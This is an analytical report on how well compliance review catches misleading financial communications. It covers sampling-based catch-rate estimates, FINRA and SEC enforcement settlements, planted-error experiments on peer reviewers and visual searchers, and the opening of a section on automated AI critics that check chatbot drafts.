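With about 500 missed violations, the estimated catch rate is 300 out of 800, or 38 percent, about the same as in the uniform sample. In general, each violation found counts as 1 divided by the probability that its message was sampled, and the estimated total is the sum of these values. A message from the risky group had a 500/8,000, or 1/16, chance of being sampled, so a violation found there counts 16 times.

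The correction works on average, but a single violation in the lightly sampled group can change the result a lot. If the firm had found no violations among the 500 ordinary messages, its estimate would have been 320 instead of 500, and if it had found two, the estimate would have been 680. A firm that moves almost all of its reading to the risky group will find more violations but know less about everyone else, which matters most when it has misjudged who is risky.

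The correction also requires that every message had some chance of selection and that the firm knows that chance. Raymond James excluded some employees who serviced customer accounts from its email surveillance. Another 1,300 or so salespeople worked in branches with their own email servers, and the firm did not apply its full keyword list to their messages. They were about a fifth of its roughly 6,100 salespeople, according to AltsWire. If a firm leaves employees out entirely, it has no sample from which to estimate their violation rate.

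Managers in the firm's branches also read emails under what Behavox calls an "honor system", in which salespeople chose which of their own messages the manager would see. A salesperson who had written something improper could leave it out. Weighting cannot correct for this, because the chance that a message reached the manager depended on what its writer wanted to hide. Emails that a firm reads because a customer has complained have a less serious form of the same problem. The firm should still read them, but leave them out of the estimate.

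A firm can serve both purposes by dividing its reading time. It can draw a small random sample from all employees to estimate how much its keyword list misses, and spend the remaining time on the people and products it considers most risky. If the firm finds violations in the random sample from a group it had considered safe, it can change its keywords and sample that group more.

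## What enforcement cases show about where review fails

Most of FINRA's cases against firms end in a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent (AWC), a settlement in which the firm accepts a penalty and consents to FINRA's findings without admitting or denying them. FINRA summarises each AWC in a monthly report. The summaries often show the step at which a review failed, which can't be determined from the failure rates for filings.

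The table sorts six settlements from April to June 2026 by that step. Some concern trades or account statements instead of sales messages, but the task is similar. A firm selects items to check, and an employee decides whether each one is acceptable.

| Where the review failed | Firm | What happened | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never submitted | Prime Number Capital | Staff and managers discussed business on unapproved messaging apps | $335,000 |
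| Never flagged | IFP Securities | Alerts stopped working properly after a change of software vendor | $100,000 |
| Flagged and cleared | Great Point Capital | Supervisors marked 130 flagged emails as compliant | $250,000 |
| Flagged and cleared | TradingBlock | Reviewers closed trading alerts with a pre-written comment | $210,000 |
| Checked against the wrong standard | Oppenheimer | Reviewers checked the figures in account statements but not the labels | $250,000 |
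| Reviewed by its own author | MCAP | Principals reviewed their own messages | $125,000 |

Four of the fines (all except IFP's and Oppenheimer's) also cover other faults, so the amounts do not measure how serious each review failure was.

### Messages outside the archive

Employees of Prime Number Capital, a New York firm, used unapproved apps to write to companies about share offerings and to the firm's clearing broker about trading in customers' accounts. Supervisors knew about the apps and sometimes joined the conversations, according to FINRA. The firm neither reviewed nor kept hundreds of these messages. A better keyword list or a larger sample would not have found them, because both cover only archived messages.

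Firms can ask employees to certify that they use only approved channels, but the certification comes from the person whose conduct is in question. FINRA found that a Florida salesperson falsely certified this while texting customers from a personal phone about recommendations, orders and complaints. Without telling the firm, the salesperson had also paid two customers more than $1,300 in total to settle complaints. FINRA imposed a $10,000 fine and a three-month suspension.

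A firm learns more by comparing its archive with records the salesperson does not control. In a case about unauthorised trading, FINRA compared a broker's phone records with the trades in customers' accounts and found many trades with no call before them. If no call or message preceded a trade, the customer may never have agreed to it, or the conversation may have taken place somewhere else.

### Alerts that never appeared

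IFP Securities, a Florida firm, switched surveillance software vendors in November 2022. The new system did not properly generate alerts when customers bought and sold mutual funds in quick succession, a pattern that can earn commissions for the salesperson at the customer's expense. The firm noticed the problem and worked with the vendor, but the system did not function until 2025. In the meantime, the firm had no other way to review those trades.

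When software fails in this way, a manager sees few alerts and may conclude there are few problems. A firm can check whether the software is working by entering a test transaction that should trigger an alert. Once IFP knew about the fault, it could also have had someone review a random sample of trades until the software worked again.

Software can also work exactly as configured and still miss violations, as Merrill Lynch's banking keyword list did. TradingBlock, a Chicago firm, used an alert for spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them, to mislead others about demand. The alert fired only if the trader cancelled within seconds of a genuine trade. In thinly traded options, a genuine order can wait minutes for a buyer or seller, so a spoofer can wait longer before cancelling. TradingBlock missed spoofing in such options by one customer account.

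### The 130 flagged emails

Great Point Capital, a Chicago firm with about 200 registered representatives in 26 branches, is the most instructive case of flagged messages. Between May 2019 and February 2022, one representative sent retail customers more than a thousand emails about private placements, which are securities that companies sell to selected investors without a public offering. According to FINRA, the emails contained misleading, exaggerated or promissory statements. Many gave customers no factual basis for judging the claims and did not explain the risks. In dozens of the emails, the representative claimed to be an investment banker but was not registered as one.

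The firm's software flagged 130 of the emails, and supervisors marked them all as compliant without escalating any, according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*. That account does not name the firm, but its facts and fine match Great Point's. The dates and the firm's size come from FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $250k fine on Great Point Capital for alleged rule violations*.

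Great Point did not enforce its procedure for escalating emails that broke the advertising rule. It acted only after a regulator's request led to an internal investigation, and then allowed the representative to resign. In the settlement of 6 April 2026, the firm accepted a censure and a $250,000 fine, with $150,000 going to FINRA and the rest to Investors Exchange, a stock exchange. The fine also covers the firm's poor surveillance of manipulative trading. A senior manager must certify within 90 days that the firm has corrected the problems.

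Two separate weaknesses combined here. If software flags a share *a* of the violating messages and reviewers stop a share *b* of those, the catch rate for the whole process is

*c* = *ab*.

At Great Point, *a* was at most 13 percent (130 of more than 1,000) and *b* was zero, so the process caught nothing. Perfect reviewers would have directly stopped only the 130 flagged emails, but one correct decision could have led the firm to read everything else the representative had sent. For repeated misconduct, the chance of at least one correct decision therefore matters more than *c*.

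The chance of catching at least one misleading email should have been high. If a reviewer has only a 5 percent chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 130 is 0.95¹³⁰, or about 0.1 percent. The supervisors did miss all 130, so their decisions were probably not independent, and Great Point effectively had far fewer than 130 chances to catch the problem. The same person may have handled most of the emails, or the supervisors may have decided early on that this representative's emails were acceptable.

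Most of the faults were easy to spot. A reader could see from the text that an email about a risky investment did not mention risk. Checking the claim to be an investment banker required outside facts, but the firm could look up its own employee's registration in minutes. This representative's 130 flags over 34 months come to about four a month, which is not an overwhelming workload on its own. But the supervisors may have had many other flagged emails to read, and the public accounts do not establish why they cleared these.

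### Alerts that reviewers closed or ignored

TradingBlock required reviewers to write a comment explaining their decision on each trading alert and to escalate potentially manipulative trading to two senior officers. But reviewers routinely closed alerts with a generic comment that the system had filled in. FINRA fined the firm $210,000 in June 2026 over this and other weaknesses in its controls against suspicious transactions.

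A manager could have discovered the habit by counting identical comments. Removing the pre-written text would help only a little, because a reviewer can still paste the same sentence into every alert or vary it slightly. It would be more informative to ask for a fact the reviewer could learn only by investigating, such as how the customer had traded the same security over the previous month.

Great Point had a similar weakness in its trading surveillance. Its procedures did not describe what junior compliance staff should evaluate or when they should escalate an alert, and no supervisor reviewed their decisions to close alerts.

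At Canaccord Genuity, more than three-quarters of the daily trade surveillance reports between October 2016 and May 2022 waited at least a year for review, and over a quarter waited at least three years, according to FINRA. Most of the reports were on electronic platforms that recorded whether anyone had reviewed them. For more than four years, neither the head of the group responsible nor the anti-money-laundering compliance officer checked those records. A compliance officer later falsified evidence of review and gave it to FINRA. The firm's $20 million fine in March 2026 covered these failures and many others.

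J.P. Morgan Securities' systems produced thousands of alerts about one representative's customers, many of whom had bought investments with borrowed money, but the firm did not reasonably act on the alerts. When markets fell in March 2020, some customers had to sell at steep losses. The firm has since paid more than $55 million to customers who complained, and it paid FINRA $3.25 million in April 2026. The alerts concerned trading rather than misleading messages, but the case shows that a large number of flags is not evidence of effective review.

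### Careful checks of the wrong thing

Oppenheimer sent more than 800 customers an estimated 150,000 account statements that listed certain mortgage-backed securities under "Government Agency Bonds". Private companies had issued the securities, and the heading wrongly suggested a government-backed guarantee. The firm reviewed samples of its statements, but its reviewers mainly checked the figures and did not check whether each holding was in the right category. After FINRA pointed out the error, the firm moved the securities to "Corporate Bonds", which was also inaccurate.

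A larger sample would not have helped, because reviewers miss almost every instance of a kind of error they are not looking for.

Principals at World Investments, a New Jersey firm, approved more than 50 exchanges of one variable annuity for another without information that the rules required them to consider. A variable annuity is an insurance contract whose value depends on investments. The firm's standard form left out important facts, such as the charge for leaving the old contract, the benefits the customer would lose, and whether the customer had made another exchange in the previous 36 months. An advertising submission form with no space for evidence would create the same problem.

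The firm also relied mainly on approving exchanges one at a time. Nobody calculated how often each salesperson recommended them, so the firm failed to identify at least two salespeople with exceptionally high rates. Each exchange might look reasonable by itself, even to a principal with a better form. FINRA fined the firm $100,000.

A British case involves a subtler omission. In the United Kingdom, an authorised firm can take responsibility for representatives who carry out regulated business on its behalf. The firm, not an individual supervisor, is called the "principal". In August 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, censured one such firm, Equity for Growth, which had approved promotions for minibonds. These are bonds that companies sell directly to investors without a stock exchange listing. According to Crowdfund Insider's *FCA Censures Equity For Growth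 (Securities) Limited* (2026), the promotions did not disclose the very high commissions charged by the firm's representatives and others, or that these would come out of investors' money.

Readers could not tell from the promotions how large the commissions were. But Equity for Growth was well placed to ask, because some of the people charging the commissions were its own representatives.

### Authors who reviewed their own messages

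MCAP, a New York trading firm with about 50 registered staff, allowed certain principals to review their own electronic messages. Its written procedures did not assign anyone else to review them. As a result, thousands of messages went without reasonable review between October 2017 and May 2024, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $125k fine on MCAP*. FINRA did not report how many, if any, were improper.

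The firm's records could also be wrong about who had done what. A former principal used a colleague's login to submit forms to FINRA about unlisted shares, which made the colleague appear responsible for more than 75 of the forms. The former principal also sent companies at least 27 emails containing material misstatements or omissions. FINRA said the firm failed to detect this because that part of the business lacked supervision, so the 27 emails do not measure how much self-review missed.

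Self-review is common enough to be a recognised problem. Lofchie comments in *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Unreviewed Communications and OTC Market Violations* that principals, particularly at smaller firms, may try to avoid review of their messages or trading accounts, and that compliance officers may find this hard to correct. A small firm may have nobody who is senior enough to challenge a principal and has no stake in the principal's business. Two principals can review each other's messages, but each then has a reason to be lenient. An outside reviewer would be more independent, though less familiar with the firm.

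BCP Securities, a Connecticut firm, published about 300 research reports on shares without FINRA's permission. Four people were mainly responsible for the substance of one or more reports, and three of the four were also responsible for supervising the reports. FINRA objected that they lacked the required registrations. They may have reviewed one another's work instead of their own, so the case is weaker evidence of self-review than MCAP's.

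### The SEC's sweeps of investment advisers

The SEC has enforced its Marketing Rule partly through sweeps, in which it investigates many firms for similar conduct. Sweeps are an efficient way to investigate and send a stronger message to the market, according to Sidley's *FY2024 in Review* (2024). The table gives the results of three sweeps, taken from the SEC's announcements in 2023, April 2024 and September 2024.

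| Announced | Advisers | Combined penalties | Range per adviser | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2023 | 9 | $850,000 | $50,000 to $175,000 | Hypothetical performance on public websites without the required policies |
| 12 April 2024 | 5 | $200,000 | $20,000 to $100,000 | Hypothetical performance on public websites without the required policies |
| 9 September 2024 | 9 | $1,240,000 | $60,000 to $325,000 | Untrue or unsupported claims, and missing disclosures about testimonials, endorsements and ratings |

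In total, 23 advisers paid $2.29 million, an average of about $100,000 each. All of them settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Hypothetical performance means results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved, such as back-tested returns. An adviser may advertise these results only if it has policies designed to make sure the results are relevant to the intended audience. Most of the 14 advisers in the first two rounds had failed to adopt or implement such policies. The SEC did not need to show that any figure was wrong, so these cases provide little evidence of how many false figures a reviewer would miss.

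GeaSphere, which paid half of the April 2024 total, had more serious faults. It made misleading statements in its advertisements and could not substantiate the performance it advertised. It also made misleading statements about its performance to a client, an investment company, which repeated them in its prospectus. The other four advisers in that round paid $20,000 to $30,000 each, and the SEC reduced their penalties because they had taken corrective steps before its staff contacted them.

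Many of the faults in the third round were easy to check. Abacus Planning Group advertised itself as a "Top 12" financial adviser when Barron's magazine had rated it "Top 1200", according to Dinsmore's *SEC Enforcement Actions Related to the Marketing Rule*. Another adviser claimed to belong to an organisation that did not exist. A third advertised two client testimonials, neither from a current client. Four advisers could not substantiate their claims to give advice free of conflicts of interest. Some of the misstatements looked like typing errors, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Nine More Advisers Fined by SEC in Ongoing Marketing Rule Sweep*.

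In December 2025 the SEC's examiners returned to similar subjects in a risk alert. Risk alerts describe what examiners have observed at firms and do not penalise anyone. This was the examination division's only alert of the year, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Exam Staff’s Latest Risk Alert Regarding Compliance with the Advisers Act* (2025). It covered disclosure and oversight of testimonials and endorsements, and the checks advisers must make before they advertise a third-party rating (Seward & Kissel, *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert*).

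Stradley Ronon's *SEC Examinations Continues to Spotlight the Marketing Rule* suggests that the SEC may now leave technical faults to examiners and reserve enforcement for more serious ones. Margaret Ryan, who became the SEC's enforcement director in August 2025, also signalled that the agency would focus more on fraud and bring fewer actions over technical violations, according to the news aggregator Reg Monitoring. Her resignation in 2026 made it less certain that this approach would continue, but SEC commissioner Hester Peirce was still emphasising regulatory restraint that June, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026*.

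If the SEC does handle technical faults privately, they will largely disappear from its enforcement record, whether or not advisers commit fewer of them.

### How much settlements can prove

Settlements don't provide the totals needed to calculate a catch rate or an escape rate for the industry. The Great Point case shows that supervisors cleared 130 misleading emails, but not how many others they stopped or how often supervisors elsewhere clear similar ones. The SEC announced how many advisers it charged in each sweep, but not how many it looked at.

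The cases also overrepresent faults that regulators can find easily. The violations in the September 2024 sweep were mostly on the advisers' public websites, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Settles with Nine Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations* (2024). Suppose a share *v* of all violations is visible in public text and the rest can be established only with internal records. If regulators find and charge a share *x* of the visible violations and a share *y* of the others, the visible share among the published cases is

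*vx* / [*vx* + (1 − *v*)*y*].

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 violations, 2,000 are visible in public text and the other 8,000 can be detected only with internal records. If regulators charge 10 percent of the visible violations and 1 percent of the others, they will charge 200 visible violations and 80 others. Visible violations will then make up 71 percent of the cases but only 20 percent of all violations.

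Some subtle violations appear in enforcement cases because regulators can demand internal records. Nicholson reports in *TPEG Fined $175K Over Marketing Materials, Failed Complaint Reporting* that TPEG Securities, a private placement specialist, paid $175,000 in January 2026 over misleading marketing materials and unreported complaints. Some of its communications combined the results of several deals into overall figures that masked how individual deals had performed, according to GRIP's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2026/3* (2026). A reviewer would have needed each deal's results to see what the combined figures hid. The violations lasted nearly six years.

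A similar bias affects which stages of review appear in enforcement cases. Great Point's software kept a record of every email that supervisors marked compliant, which gave FINRA unusually clear evidence. Prime Number's archive held no such record of its missing messages. Failures that leave good records are easier to prove, so counting settlements by stage would not show which stage fails most often.

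Regulators' priorities also affect which cases appear in the record. Morgan Lewis lists trade reporting, anti-money-laundering controls and failures to act in customers' best interest as FINRA's continuing enforcement priorities in June 2026, which helps explain why so many of the cases here concern trades. Morgan Lewis also describes an outside review that recommended reforms to FINRA's enforcement programme, including some to improve its consistency and transparency.

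Fines are also a poor guide to how much a review missed. The brokerage firm Tradier paid $75,000 after omitting hundreds of customer complaints from its reports to FINRA, while tastytrade paid $200,000 after omitting at least 71. The cases may differ in other ways, and FINRA sometimes lowers a fine because a firm has little money.

Because the firms settled, no hearing tested the findings. A firm may accept findings it disputes because fighting them would cost more than the fine. The evidence is strongest for facts that come directly from a firm's systems, such as how many emails its supervisors marked compliant. Findings about what caused a failure are less certain, because other weaknesses may have contributed. The cases can also be out of date by the time they appear. Great Point settled four years after the last of the emails, and its procedures may have changed by then.

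Even so, one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. The Great Point case shows that reviewers can clear every flagged violation, including obvious ones, so a firm cannot treat the share of violations its software flags as its catch rate. TradingBlock, Canaccord and MCAP show that a comment, a record of review or a name on a form does not prove that the right person examined the item. The principal's name and the date in an advertising archive do not prove it either.

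The cases also show that such failures can last for years without the firm's routine checks catching them. At Great Point, the problem emerged when someone had to look at the emails again. Without waiting for a regulator, a firm could have an independent person reread a random sample of the flagged emails that its reviewers have cleared. If 5 percent of the cleared emails were violations, and the second reader recognised every violation, rereading about 60 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

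## What planted-error experiments show about human reviewers

FINRA's figures aren't enough to calculate the share of faults that principals catch, because nobody knows how many faults the drafts contained. Researchers who plant faults in a document know how many they planted, so they can calculate the share of those that reviewers catch.

No one appears to have published a planted-error test of advertising or compliance reviewers. Compliance staff do commonly create dummy trades, data files and messages to check that controls work, according to Global Relay's *Something phishy* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of message-capture software. Some banks reportedly send fake messages to employees' phones to find out who does business on unapproved apps. But these tests often don't check the reviewer's decision. In *FINRA Rule 2210 Compliance for Copilot-Drafted Communications*, an online guide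 to testing controls on Microsoft's AI assistant, the tester sends an email containing "guaranteed returns" and checks that it reaches the review queue, but nobody has to decide whether the email is acceptable.

A firm that plants a fault knows where it is, so it can check whether reviewers catch it. Real violations that reviewers miss stay hidden until something else reveals them, which is why MirrorWeb, another vendor, calls missed violations hard to test for "by definition".

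The nearest experiments come from medical journals, whose reviewers also judge a text before publication, and from laboratory searches for rare objects.

### Journal reviewers and inserted errors

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Of the 221 reviewers who replied, the typical one found two errors and 16 percent found none. No reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

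A later trial at the BMJ also tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing that the papers were part of a study. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got no training. On that first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 percent. The table gives the averages for the other two papers.

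| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper, 2 to 3 months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 |

At first, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine major errors than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, is slightly more favourable to training. It reports averages of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, apparently from the same third paper, and rates the evidence as low-certainty. Even on those figures, trained reviewers missed almost two-thirds of the major errors.

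Reviewers did better at judging the paper as a whole. On the second paper, 76 percent of the untrained group correctly recommended rejection, although they had found only about a quarter of the major errors. Among trained reviewers, the figure was 84 percent after the workshop and 92 percent after self-teaching. One serious error is enough reason to reject a paper. In compliance review, however, the share of faults found matters more than the share of bad drafts rejected, because a principal usually sends a draft back for correction, and if the writer repairs only the faults the principal named, the others go out to customers.

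Greenhalgh, a professor who had taken part in a planted-error experiment, objected in a letter to Times Higher Education that reviewers stop once they have found enough to reject a paper, and that nobody had asked for a full list. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped early. But that can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who didn't reject the papers had no reason to stop after one fatal flaw, and they found fewer errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), the error reviewers noticed most often was a bias in how the trial assigned participants to groups. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper found it, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did.

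Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided the problem by asking only for discrepancies. They gave 260 people a published report on a heart treatment and told them to look in its tables and figures for statements that could not both be true. The report contained 39 such discrepancies, all made by its original authors. The readers found 4.7 percent of them on average, and 62 percent found none. Half the readers were medical students, but the median for the rest was also zero.

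These volunteers typically spent 20 minutes on the task and had no responsibility for the result. Only 30 percent described searching both of the main tables for discrepancies, so many of them did not do quite what the researchers had asked. The experiment also shows why it is useful to plant errors. When faults occur naturally, the researchers' list of them may be incomplete, and if it is, the measured catch rate is too high. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies after a long analysis, and their readers found two more.

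### Missing facts and good news

A principal's hardest task is noticing what a text leaves out. Journal reviewers are poor at this too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Omissions are also hard for software to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors to test AI reviewers, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions.

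The experiment closest to a principal reading persuasive text used two versions of an invented trial report. In one the treatment worked, and in the other it made no difference. The methods sections were identical and both versions contained planted errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by an association of science editors, says that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals took part. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* gives the results:

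| | Treatment worked | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, average | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Journal reviewers found half as many errors when a paper reported a positive result, and they gave the same methods a higher score. Nearly every advertisement reports a positive result, so a principal who reads that a fund returned 61.99 percent may be less inclined to ask how. Unlike the journal reviewers, the principal also works for a firm that profits from the advertisement.

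In other respects a principal has an easier job. An advertisement may be 60 words long, and the rules name many of the items it must contain. The principal can also demand documents from the writer and is accountable for the approval. Principals therefore probably catch a larger share of the faults visible in the text than the 29 to 33 percent that reviewers caught in the BMJ trial.

A journal reviewer gets a methods section meant to disclose how the results were obtained, but an advertisement has nothing like it. A third is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of the share of subtle violations that a principal would catch by reading only the advertisement.

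### Rare faults and inattentive readers

Reviewers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated luggage for weapons and tools. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments found the same effect with simpler pictures, such as a letter T among Ls, and with trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of targets when no more than one picture in ten contains one.

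One explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to give up sooner. Another is that their attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation, based on tracking the attention of 60 people as they searched for common or rare targets. The distinction matters because a rule that forces people to spend longer on each item would not help someone whose mind is wandering.

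This applies more to a brokerage firm's review of flagged emails than to its review of advertising. Faulty advertising drafts are not especially rare, since FINRA still finds fault with about one approved filing in ten. But people who monitor communications at financial firms told A-Team Insight that more than 90 percent of their alerts were false, and some put the share as high as 99 percent. On those figures, between one and ten flagged messages in a hundred are violations, which is the range in which laboratory searchers do badly. A keyword list that flags too much may therefore make reviewers less attentive as well as take up their time. The rarity of violations could help explain how supervisors at Great Point cleared all 130 flagged emails.

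Laboratory searches are only loosely comparable to compliance review. They take a few seconds and the target is an object on the screen, whereas a principal reads sentences and may be looking for one that isn't there. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, twelve people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything belonging to a broader category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5 percent of them but only 5 percent of the specific objects. Category targets were also harder to find when both kinds were equally common. A missing expense ratio resembles a specific object, while misleading content, such as a flattering start date, resembles a category. A principal may therefore reliably find the first and miss the second in the same draft.

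### Reviewers who get advice from a machine

Software that suggests faults could help reviewers find them, or could lead reviewers to stop looking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check creditors' court filings against a list of legal requirements. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 to 94 percent. On one requirement, the balance outstanding when the creditor wrote off the debt, it cut errors by 62 percent. Reviews also took 24 to 34 percent less time. Most of the improvement was in precision (reviewers' positive findings were right more often), and there was no evidence that reviewers missed more.

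That is encouraging for the parts of an advertisement review that involve looking up a required item. The assistant cited the relevant passages, so people could check its answer against the file, but it could not have cited a passage for a fact missing from the file.

*EduPanel* (2026) found a more mixed result from wrong advice. Experts rated teaching videos and saw an AI system's ratings, some of which contained errors the researchers had planted. The experts detected 29 percent of two-point errors, 41 percent of three-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. But they changed only 17 percent of their own ratings when the AI was right (of 960) and 21 percent when it was wrong (of 312). Their reluctance protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using much of the good advice.

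The more worrying case for compliance is a machine that flags nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. In aviation and monitoring tasks, users of older automated systems overlooked problems the systems failed to flag and acted on wrong advice from them. There is also evidence of the bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Nobody seems to have measured the bias in principals.

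A calculation shows what would be at stake. As in the Great Point case, the machine flags a share *a* of violations and the reviewer stops a share *b* of those. If the reviewer also stops a share *u* of the unflagged violations, the catch rate is

*c* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

Suppose a principal working alone catches 40 percent of each kind of violation. With the machine, the principal catches 80 percent of the violations it flags but only 20 percent of the rest, because the principal has become less vigilant.

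| Kind of violation | Share the machine flags | Catch rate alone | Catch rate with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text | 70% | 40% | 62% |
| Subtle | 10% | 40% | 26% |

With these invented figures, the machine raises the catch rate for any kind of violation it flags more than a third of the time and lowers it for the others. If most violations are visible, the firm's overall catch rate rises, and a manager may not notice that subtle violations now escape more often. To check for this, the firm could plant faults it knows the machine does not flag. It could also have principals record their own objections before they see the machine's.

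### Remedies that researchers have tested

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review earlier attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed.

| Remedy | Result for rare targets |
|---|---|
| Showing people which parts of the picture they had not looked at | No improvement |
| Making people wait before they could answer | People still missed rare targets more often |
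| Filming people as they searched | Better detection overall, but the same disadvantage for rare targets |
| Showing half of the items at a time | No improvement |
| Having two people search | Mixed results |
| Asking which item most resembles the target | Disadvantage gone, but people pick something every time |
| The same question, then "is it a target?" | Disadvantage returned |

The second row is a reason to be wary of a mandatory minimum time for each approval. The last two rows suggest a partial remedy. A firm could ask the principal to name the claim in each draft that is most likely to mislead, and require the writer to document that claim whether or not the principal objects to it. The principal would then not have to make the yes-or-no judgement that people fail at, though some of the paperwork would be unnecessary.

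Incentives may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets had unequal rewards than when they had equal ones, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

Checklists have a mixed record. Emails reminding journal reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist raised the share of items that papers reported adequately by only about 2 percentage points, and Cochrane concludes that such reminders have little or no effect. Yet trained early-career researchers using COBPeer, a tool that takes the reader through such items, detected inadequate reporting more often than journals' usual reviewers did. The two groups differed in their members and training as well as the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. But reviewers who have to answer a question about each item can't skip it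 as easily as they could ignore an email. For omissions, a specific question such as "Is this return before or after fees?" is also easier to answer than "Is anything missing?"

The evidence for adding a second reader is stronger. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists independently read 100 trial reports and a senior colleague made a final check, identifying 479 discrepancies in total. Of these, 299 were found by only one scientist, 78 by two, and 69 by all three. The senior colleague added the other 33. On average, one scientist found 46 percent of the total and a pair found 72 percent, while all three together found 93 percent. The true shares are lower because the total leaves out discrepancies that all four people missed.

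A second reader helps most when the first one misses errors at random. More readers add little if an error is hard for everyone to spot. None of the 260 people in the experiment by Cole and colleagues noticed that the paper implied that one patient had an impossible negative score on a heart-failure scale.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, and only planting targets improved detection. They inserted a burst of searches in which targets were common and told people after each search whether they had been right, but people also raised more false alarms. Becker and colleagues tested planted targets on 102 students. Each student searched 250 pictures, 25 of which contained a target, both with and without 50 extra searches that included feedback. Half of the students got the extra searches in a burst, while the rest got scattered ones that always contained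 a target. Both versions improved detection of the real targets without increasing false alarms.

The improvement was greatest for targets like the planted ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os, those who saw mostly planted Ts improved mainly at finding Ts. A firm that plants only "guaranteed returns" may therefore train its reviewers to look for guarantees but do little to help them catch the subtle faults it most needs to catch. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not raise detection above that of double screening, which uses a second reader.

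Airports routinely plant fake threats to test their screeners. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, alerts the screener at once when a detected threat was artificial, and keeps a monthly score. Screeners who score too low must retrain. A brokerage firm could do the same with drafts or flagged emails, provided it removed all planted items before any reached a customer.

Becker and colleagues concluded that planting works mainly because it makes targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. In the version of their experiment that scattered the planted items, those items raised the share of pictures with a target from 10 to 25 percent. A firm that plants many faults for one month will therefore probably measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers achieve in the other eleven months. Planting a few faults all year would give a more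 accurate catch rate, and might also keep reviewers looking for faults.

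## How well automated critics detect misleading outputs

Researchers have tested automated critics more often than human reviewers because an automated critic can check thousands of planted faults in an afternoon. In tests from 2025 and 2026, catch rates ranged from zero to 97 percent, and some of the critics that caught the most faults also raised many false alarms.

### How a critic reaches a verdict

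Suppose Marlow Securities runs a chatbot, and a customer asks it whether the Alder Ridge Income Fund is safe. The chatbot drafts a reply, and a program sends the draft to the critic with the written standard and any source documents, such as a breakdown of the fund's payments. The critic returns a list of faults or a score, such as 0.6 for a 60 percent chance that the draft breaks the standard. The program blocks any draft whose score reaches Marlow's threshold, so it would block this one at a threshold of 0.5 but send it to the customer at a threshold of 0.7.

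Lowering the threshold for flagging a text catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on which error is worse. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on passages from financial reports. The researchers and their partners at the accounting firm PwC Germany most wanted to avoid passing a text that breaks a rule, which favours a low threshold.

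Critics also differ in how they learn the standard. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. It can be small and fast, but its developers may have to retrain it when the rules change. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives the rules in its instructions, so a firm can change a rule by editing the text. However, the PwC study found that the same prompts did not perform consistently across models. A firm that replaces its judge's underlying model therefore has to retest the prompt.

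Some critics also guide revisions. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model explains what a news headline leaves out, then uses that explanation to rewrite the headline with at most three extra words.

How well a critic detects problems also depends on what it is asked to do. *FinRule-Bench* (2026) tests models on financial statements by asking them to check a single accounting principle, pick the one broken principle from a list, or find several violations at once. A principal reviewing a draft advertisement usually has to do the last of these.

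### Checking advertisements and financial text against rules

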